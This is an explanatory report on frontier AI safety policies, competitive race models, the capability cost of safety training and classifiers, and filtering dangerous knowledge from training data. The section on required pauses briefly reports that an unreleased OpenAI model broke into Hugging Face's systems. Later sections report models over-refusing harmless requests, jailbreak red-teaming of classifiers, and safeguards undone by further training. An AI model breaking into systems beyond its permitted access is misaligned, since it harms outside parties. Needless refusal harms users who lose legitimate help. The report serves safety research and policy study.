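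Anthropic lists these plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under those recommendations, a developer should make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, so a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough for release. That is a reasonable way to handle thresholds that nobody can rule out a model having crossed. But Anthropic expressly declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

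Anthropic made a large change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises.

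### Whether benefits count

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its advice on the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. This list leaves out benefits to users, but they count indirectly because the group tries to recommend measures that disrupt as little as possible. OpenAI also states that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". In practice, this favours classifiers and trusted access over leaving a skill out of training.

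Google DeepMind weighs benefits more openly. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". For models that reach its cybersecurity level, it recommends only moderately strict protection against theft, partly because stricter security would slow innovation. It may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

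Anthropic's policy is the most explicit of the three. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. But this comparison covers the models as they are, so a model can pass even when one skill accounts for most of the danger. In the invented example from the theory section, the benefit of full release is ten times the expected harm, yet leaving out one skill is better still. A company that asks only whether total benefits exceed total risks would miss this. None of the three policies requires a separate comparison for each skill, which is probably their largest gap for small capability gains.

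The policies handle moving baselines better than one might expect. OpenAI defines its High level in biology relative to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels relative to a world without generative AI, and Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons relative to a world with only the best models of 2023. A rival's release therefore can't push a model back below these thresholds, but it can still affect what a company does after a model has crossed one.

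### European law and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its July 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must define tiers for each risk, based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also allow for uncertainty in its estimates, so a model just under a tier is not automatically acceptable.

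A signatory may continue development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include restricting the model, withholding it or withdrawing it from the market. The code does not require signatories to weigh the risks against the benefits. But companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one that values the benefits highly can set more permissive criteria if it can justify them to the regulator.

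The code also covers some harms that companies have dropped from their own policies. OpenAI used to have thresholds for persuasion and now handles it through usage rules and monitoring. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing but agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem. Any company that signs the code's safety chapter must still assess harmful manipulation.

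California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its published commitments also breaks the law. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both the Californian law and the European code. It overlaps only partly with the company's own thresholds, so anyone checking OpenAI's obligations has to read both.

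The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. These steps concern how a company organises itself. They don't set a capability level at which it must hold something back, and they include no method for weighing benefits against harm. How useful they are for decisions about single skills will depend on whether auditors can check that a restriction works.

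Such checks are needed because a written rule is good evidence of what a company has promised but weak evidence of what it does. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Reading the company's framework could not settle the dispute, because its text was the same before and after. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its own main procedures. This would provide better evidence of what the company does, although the reviewers will not assess whether its decisions were good.

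### Why competition makes developers less careful

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the best-known model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI first. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete caution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

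A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams choose without knowing anyone's capability, even their own. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. But its own victory, which has a probability of 1/n, becomes less safe. The gain and the loss balance when

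s = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and two completely hostile teams, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), both choose complete caution and there is no disaster. A larger μ also helps, because differences in skill then matter more than cutting corners.

Knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. When the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds, because a team that finds itself weak takes more risk to compensate. If all teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it.

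The model does not fit every kind of harm. In it, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas criminals can misuse any AI system that a company releases, including the fifth best. The model also assumes that each unit of safety takes away a unit of capability. A developer loses much less than that by giving up a skill few customers want, so competition should threaten narrow restrictions less than expensive general precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such precaution, a monitoring system whose overhead the company puts at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for research.

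Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also model competitors who trade safety against performance. This trade-off creates a further problem, because better knowledge of safety can lead developers to take more risk. In an invented example, two developers can each be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but one that rushes against a careful rival wins 90% of the time. A safe win is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. At first, a careful winner causes a disaster 5% of the time and a rushed winner 50% of the time. When both are careful, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Rushing instead would lower that to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so neither has a reason to switch.

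Now suppose that safety research reduces the two risks to 2% and 20%. Staying careful is worth 0.49, but rushing against a careful rival is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so both developers rush. The chance of disaster is 20%, four times what it was before the research, even though each way of working became much safer.

More safety knowledge increases the danger here because it makes rushing worthwhile without making it as safe as being careful was before. If the research had reduced the risk from rushing to 4%, both would still have rushed, but the world would have been slightly safer than at the start. Danger could increase in the same way if a company released a skill it would otherwise have withheld because it had a better classifier. The result is safer only if the classifier prevents nearly as much harm as withholding the skill did.

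### Clauses about rivals

All three companies have written competition into their policies.

| Company | When the clause applies | What it allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it | Lower required safeguards in that field | No meaningful increase in overall risk; public acknowledgement; safeguards still stricter than the rival's, with information to prove it |
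| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards | Treating its own release as adding less risk | Approval by an internal body |
| Anthropic | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead | Continuing despite the high risk | An account of rivals, benefits and its own efforts to get regulation; approval by the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison plays a major role |

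Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems, but it also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI may lower its own safeguards only as far as the conditions allow.

One argument for such clauses is that a restriction prevents little harm when attackers can easily use another model, yet the careful company still loses customers and perhaps influence. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Another argument is that such clauses make companies more honest. A company under enough pressure will probably weaken its safeguards anyway, and a clause that forces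 it to announce the change is better than a strict promise that it quietly abandons.

However, the least careful company gains a great deal of power over the rest. Suppose its safeguards stop 30% of misuse while everyone else's stop 90%. OpenAI's third condition would let another company drop to 31%, since it would still be stricter than the least careful one. The first condition should prevent this, because a fall from 90% to 31% would normally add to the overall risk. But the company lowering its safeguards judges for itself whether the increase is meaningful, and it could reach 31% through a series of small steps that each look harmless. A rival's safeguards are also hard to measure from outside, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to underestimate them.

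OpenAI's clause seems the best of the three on this point because outsiders can check a public announcement. Google DeepMind's clause doesn't require the company to announce that a rival's model affected the decision. Anthropic requires the most senior approval, but it doesn't require its safeguards to stay above a rival's. All three clauses are easiest to defend for a skill such as finding well-known software flaws, where an attacker can switch to another model. They are hardest to defend for accidents and loss of control, where the risks from different developers add up.

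Anthropic also has commitments that work in the opposite direction. If it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards, delaying if necessary. This is close to what a leader should do under the race model, in which a bigger lead allows more caution. Both promises apply only to models that reach the threshold for automated research, so they do not cover withholding a hacking or biology skill from a less capable model. For those models, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost.

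### Required pauses

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for required training pauses. The reasoning in Anthropic's policy shows why a company might want a requirement when it won't promise to pause alone. A developer that pauses voluntarily loses its position, while a rule that binds everyone leaves their relative positions much as they were. In the invented case above, after the safety research, both developers would rush without a law, and each could expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A law that forced both to be careful would raise that to 0.49.

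A legal pause only works if it binds every major competitor. If it bound American companies but not Chinese ones, the American companies would lose ground, just as a company that pauses voluntarily loses ground to its rivals. How serious this is depends on the size of the lead. A country that is two years ahead can pause for three months and stay ahead, but one that is two months ahead may not be able to.

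A law also needs a trigger that a court or regulator can apply, and Anthropic's experience suggests that such a trigger is hard to define. The company revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Legislatures usually can't correct a poor definition as quickly as a company can, and developers would have a strong incentive to train models that stay just below the legal threshold. Companies that are already ahead might also welcome a pause because it protects their lead, so lawmakers should be wary of letting them write the trigger.

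For most of these skills, a pause also gives up much more than necessary. It delays every improvement in the next model, including its medical and educational uses, when the danger may lie in one skill that the developer could block at release. But blocking a skill at release doesn't prevent harm that a model causes during training or testing. In the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

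## Experiments: how much capability safety training and filters cost

In the race model, each unit of safety takes away one unit of capability. Researchers can check how realistic that is by giving a model the same tests, unrelated to safety, before and after a safety measure. If a model solves 80 of 100 maths problems before safety training and 76 afterwards, the alignment tax on maths is 4 points.

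This method measures the side effects of safety training and filters. When a developer trains a model to refuse exploit requests, the loss of exploit writing is intended, and a maths test won't detect it. In the cost-benefit test, L includes both the intended loss and the side effects. The side effects deserve separate attention because they can affect everyone, including people who would never ask for an exploit.

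### Three kinds of tax

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) describes three drawbacks of aligning a model. The performance tax is how much lower the aligned model scores than its unaligned version. The development tax is the money and effort that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for people who rate answers. The time-to-deployment tax is how long alignment delays release. Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI at the time, guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model in three because it reused much of the code and data.

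Leike also converts performance taxes into computing power. A weaker model can sometimes make up for its weakness by producing several answers and keeping the best one. If it needs two answers every time to match the unaligned model, the computing cost doubles, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, the cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, but that counts the first answer on the harder tasks as an extra, although the unaligned model would have needed it too.)

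The conversion lets a developer compare a training method that lowers scores with a filter that uses more computing power. The conversion fails when extra attempts don't help. A model that refuses a harmless chemistry question will probably refuse it four times in a row, so the user can't get the answer by using more computing power.

The tax a developer can bear depends on what the model is for. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch models. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the two rivals, though they also differed in other ways. A company that uses a model for its own alignment research can accept a much higher tax. If that research costs 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% raises the research cost to only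 11% of the development cost.

### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on the safety tax, the loss of capability from safety training, to a 2021 paper in which Amanda Askell and colleagues considered whether aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Leike, a co-author, reports that scores fell on some question-answering and translation tests, and that mixing ordinary text back into the training removed most but not all of the loss.

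Yong Lin and colleagues studied this more systematically in 2024. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and merging the models from before and after the training worked best of the remedies they tested.

Much larger losses have appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, or weights. Other researchers had made it by giving reasoning training to an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues then gave it five rounds of safety training on 1,000 examples, using one of two datasets:

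- **DirectRefusal** pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and an immediate refusal.
- **SafeChain** pairs harmful questions with long chains of thought from another reasoning model.

They measured reasoning on competition maths (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge how many of the answers were harmful. The results below are percentages.

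| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training made the model more capable and much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers.

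Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models built from the same Qwen model. With DirectRefusal, both lost about 15 points on GPQA. SafeChain's effects were less consistent. With it, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers lost only 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

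These results show how badly safety training can go, but they probably overstate how much capability a careful developer would lose. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors. Every example taught the model to think briefly and stop, and the training data included no maths problems to teach it when to keep thinking. "Harmful" is also a broad category here, and includes requests far less dangerous than virus design. One of the questions that Huang and colleagues use as an illustration asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word.

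### Methods that shrink the loss

Xie and colleagues suspected that the training examples caused the loss of capability. Safety datasets usually contain another model's reasoning, so training on them also pushes the target model towards an unfamiliar way of reasoning. In distribution-grounded refinement, the target model rewrites each example in its own words. A filter then replaces any rewrite that rambles or comments on the task with the original example.

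Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut the average accuracy of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%, avoiding about three quarters of the loss. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with ordinary training and to 96.3% with the rewritten examples. On another dataset, STAR-1, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost, so unfamiliar wording can't explain all of the loss.

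Some of the measured loss may come from how the models gave their answers rather than from lost ability. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 10%, two of the safety-trained models scored 4.3% and 7.6%. A model that does worse than guessing has probably run out of space before answering or put its answer in the wrong form. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so experiments with 1,000 examples may use many more than they need.

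In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculate which change to the model would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. If the safety change would make reasoning worse, they remove the part that conflicts. For example, the safety change might be 3 units along one axis and −1 along another, while reasoning improves in the positive direction of the second axis. The method then drops the −1 and keeps the 3. This protects reasoning as long as the steps are small.

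They tried it on versions of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Average scores in maths, coding and general knowledge barely changed:

| Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 |

For the full model, with 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues give only a general-knowledge score, which fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

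The model still got worse in some ways. The 7-billion-parameter version now refused 22.3% of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, up from 4.7%. Without extra training against such mistakes, it refused 47.7%. Its average reasoning score was stable, but its score on LiveCodeBench, one of the two coding tests, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. So the method nearly eliminates the average loss in reasoning performance, but may make the model more likely to refuse a user's innocent question about poisons.

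Safety measures can also start earlier, while a model is still learning from large amounts of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made about 1% of the text synthetic stories and articles in which AI systems behave well. In test scenarios with two possible actions, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. After all the models had received the same further training, the average score on seven capability tests was 2 to 4 points lower for those trained on the extra text.

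Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, which is fair for the average but not for every test. In the version with the extra text throughout training, accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, it fell from 66% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They could afford only one training run per version, so some of this may be chance.

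OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. Midtraining, a stage between the main training on text and the final training for tasks, used 230,000 of Tice's documents and was followed by reinforcement learning on maths and code. The researchers found no significant loss of capability, but also no meaningful improvement in alignment on realistic chat and agent tests. On some of those tests, a model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than one that had read about well-behaved AI.

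Anthropic's fellows programme has tried to automate the search for better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and tried them on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a safety test the agents had never seen.

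A capability check rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. General knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten winning methods. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These methods still passed because each test used only 200 to 300 questions, so the check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not prove that capability is unchanged.

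Their work may do more to lower the other two taxes. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

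### A geometric theory of the tax

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a geometric explanation for the size of the tax, which varies widely across these results. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the points in one particular direction makes the model safer, and that each capability also has its own direction. Training can move the points only a limited distance, B, because developers penalise changes that take a model too far from its original state.

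The tax rate, τ, measures how much the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions. Let v be the safety direction, with length 1, and let Pv be its projection, or shadow, on the space that the capability directions span. Then

τ = |Pv|²

With a single capability direction at an angle α to the safety direction, the rate is cos² α. It is zero at 90°, where the directions don't overlap, about 3% at 80°, and 50% at 45°.

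A rate of 50% does not mean that the model loses half of its capability. The rate determines how much safety a developer can get for free. If training moves the points only at right angles to every capability direction, the capabilities stay as they were and the safety gain is

B × √(1 − τ)

The largest possible gain is B. A developer can get 98% of it at 80° and 71% at 45° without losing any capability. The method in *SAVeR²* follows a similar principle by removing the part of each safety change that would harm reasoning.

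Squaring also removes the sign that shows whether an overlap helps or hurts. By Young's equations, training for maximum safety raises the capability if the angle is 45° and lowers it by the same amount if the angle is 135°, but τ is 50% in both cases. A developer would need to know the angle as well as τ.

Some overlaps exist only because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited space, and the theory predicts that these shrink as models grow. If 100 unrelated capabilities point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, they add about 100 / 4,096, or 2.4%, to the tax rate, and doubling the number of dimensions halves that. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves and would persist at any size. Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulation may overlap in this way, since both depend on modelling what a reader believes and feels. The same would apply to spear phishing.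 Developers could test whether a dangerous skill is separable by measuring whether the overlap keeps shrinking in larger models.

All of this depends on the strong assumptions that safety and capabilities behave like straight directions, that training changes the model only slightly, and that the developer has identified the right safety direction. The theory also describes only average behaviour, and Young expects the tax to be higher for safety that has to withstand determined attackers. The theory has not yet been tested directly. Young presents no experiments and doesn't count earlier findings as evidence, because other theories would fit them too.

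### What classifiers cost

A safety classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so it cannot damage the model's reasoning, but it uses computing power and can block harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured both effects for a system at Anthropic. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

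To test an early version, they offered 405 people up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but that version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

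Anthropic's next system needed much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate harmfulness from numbers the main model already computes. For Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one). The model needs roughly 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the computation. On a fixed set of known jailbreaks, probes were about as robust as separate classifiers, but this test didn't measure how well they would hold up against attackers who adapt to them.

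*Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, cites Anthropic's figure for the newer system's computing overhead, roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. This rate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.38 points, which counted all additional refusals, not only the mistaken ones. But the drop in computing overhead is too large to be explained by differences in definition.

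In the cost-benefit test, a cost of 1% makes C small enough that the decision depends mainly on what users lose. The low refusal rate is harder to generalize to other skills, because these classifiers look for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, which few people ask about even for innocent reasons. A classifier for hacking has to process many ordinary requests from programmers, so how often it flags requests in real use has to be measured separately.

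Reducing the compute that filters use can also weaken protection. A common method is to run a lightweight screen on all traffic and a stronger classifier only on what the screen flags. *Exstill* points out that the stronger classifier then cannot catch anything the screen misses.

### Can the tax be negative?

The best possible case in LessWrong's entry is no tax, but some alignment researchers think the tax can be negative, meaning that a safety measure would make a model better at other things. InstructGPT is a popular example. Leike reports that people significantly preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because a model that has only learned to continue text is hard to use. He adds that alignment training sometimes raised benchmark scores too. If this were common, developers would adopt safety measures out of self-interest, and competition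 would stop being an obstacle.

The argument depends on the choice of baseline. Human feedback taught InstructGPT both to follow instructions and to avoid harmful answers, and it is probably popular because it follows instructions. A better baseline would be the same model trained only to be helpful. Leike also notes that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may reduce capability further.

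Small benchmark gains are weak evidence. The smallest model in *SAVeR²* improved by about 1.5 points on average, but nearly half of that gain came from one more correct answer on a 30-question maths exam.

A safety measure is most likely to make a model more useful when it corrects a fault users dislike, such as flattering people or inventing facts. Withholding a skill, such as writing exploits, can't make the model better at that skill, so the best a developer can hope for is that its other capabilities stay the same.

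### Limits of the measurements

University groups can afford to retrain open models with a few billion parameters, so most of the published before-and-after comparisons use models of that size. The largest model covered here, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025 and is far behind current systems. If Young is right about crowding, larger models should lose less capability from safety training. Companies could check this by publishing scores for their own models before and after safety training.

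The benchmarks are a further weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used tests in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for small differences to be meaningful. It also cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A one-point loss on such a test could be noise, and a test that has become too easy could miss a real loss. Benchmarks also usually cover subjects far from the skills that developers consider restricting, so a model could keep its full score in school maths while getting much worse at toxicology or at finding flaws in code.

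Averages are least informative when a few users bear most of the loss. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences for danger, a defensive task. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences, so a cautious model doesn't have to refuse a large share of harmless sequences by mistake.

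If one request in 10,000 were for screening a harmless sequence, refusing 37.6% of those requests would raise the overall refusal rate by less than 0.004 percentage points. Few tests of general performance would detect that, but a laboratory that relied on the model would quickly notice. To find such losses, developers have to separately test the work closest to the restricted skill, using tasks from toxicologists, vaccine researchers and security testers.

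## Leaving dangerous skills out of training: experiments and released models

Refusal training and classifiers leave a dangerous skill in the model. Developers and researchers have tried to keep such skills out or remove them in four ways: filtering the training data, confining knowledge of a subject to parts of the network that they can delete, removing knowledge from a finished model, and not training on certain kinds of tasks.

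### Filtering the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether filtering the training data could keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training data and 9% in the final stage of training. In a weaker version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and let nearly half of them back in. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

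A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio, the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge, by always picking the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, on which the filtered models scored near chance. They found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

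The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the missing subject during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, while earlier safeguards added after training had mostly failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a business might do innocently, did not restore the knowledge.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper with each question. Adding circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this. But no defence they tested withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. That is reassuring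 if the attacker only lacks facts, but less so if the attacker can't understand or apply them.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The paper calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above chance, which fell by 2.9 of 8.7 points. The unfiltered model knew so little that the test can't show how much the filter would remove from a stronger one. Filtering caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose, but as it became stricter, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology was the first to suffer. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

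They also found that a good classifier doesn't always make a good filter. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a synthetic test needed too much compute to run on all the data, so they tried using it to recheck only the documents a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter.

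Companies say little about how they filter their training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, which mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, complained to Fortune that the large developers are "incredibly secretive" about this work.

Filtering out whole documents is crude because a useful article may contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real weapons skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens, then either ignored those tokens when updating the model or hid them from it altogether.

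Hiding the tokens left the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

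Some researchers worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

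### Confining a subject to parts that can be deleted

Any dangerous text that a filter misses goes into training as usual. To make such mistakes less harmful, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of each layer of the network for the dangerous subject. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as dangerous can change only the reserved part.
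- Text labelled as safe trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off.
- Unlabelled text can change everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. The method works even when many labels are missing, because the model already uses the reserved part for the dangerous subject and stores most of the unlabelled material on that subject there too. Shilov and colleagues showed this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from one million.

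They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed knowledge of biology. At any given level of general ability, masking left the model knowing less biology than filtering did. A strict filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment reduced the model's knowledge of those subjects more than masking did. But the masked model would have needed about 5% more computing power in training to make up its loss in general knowledge.

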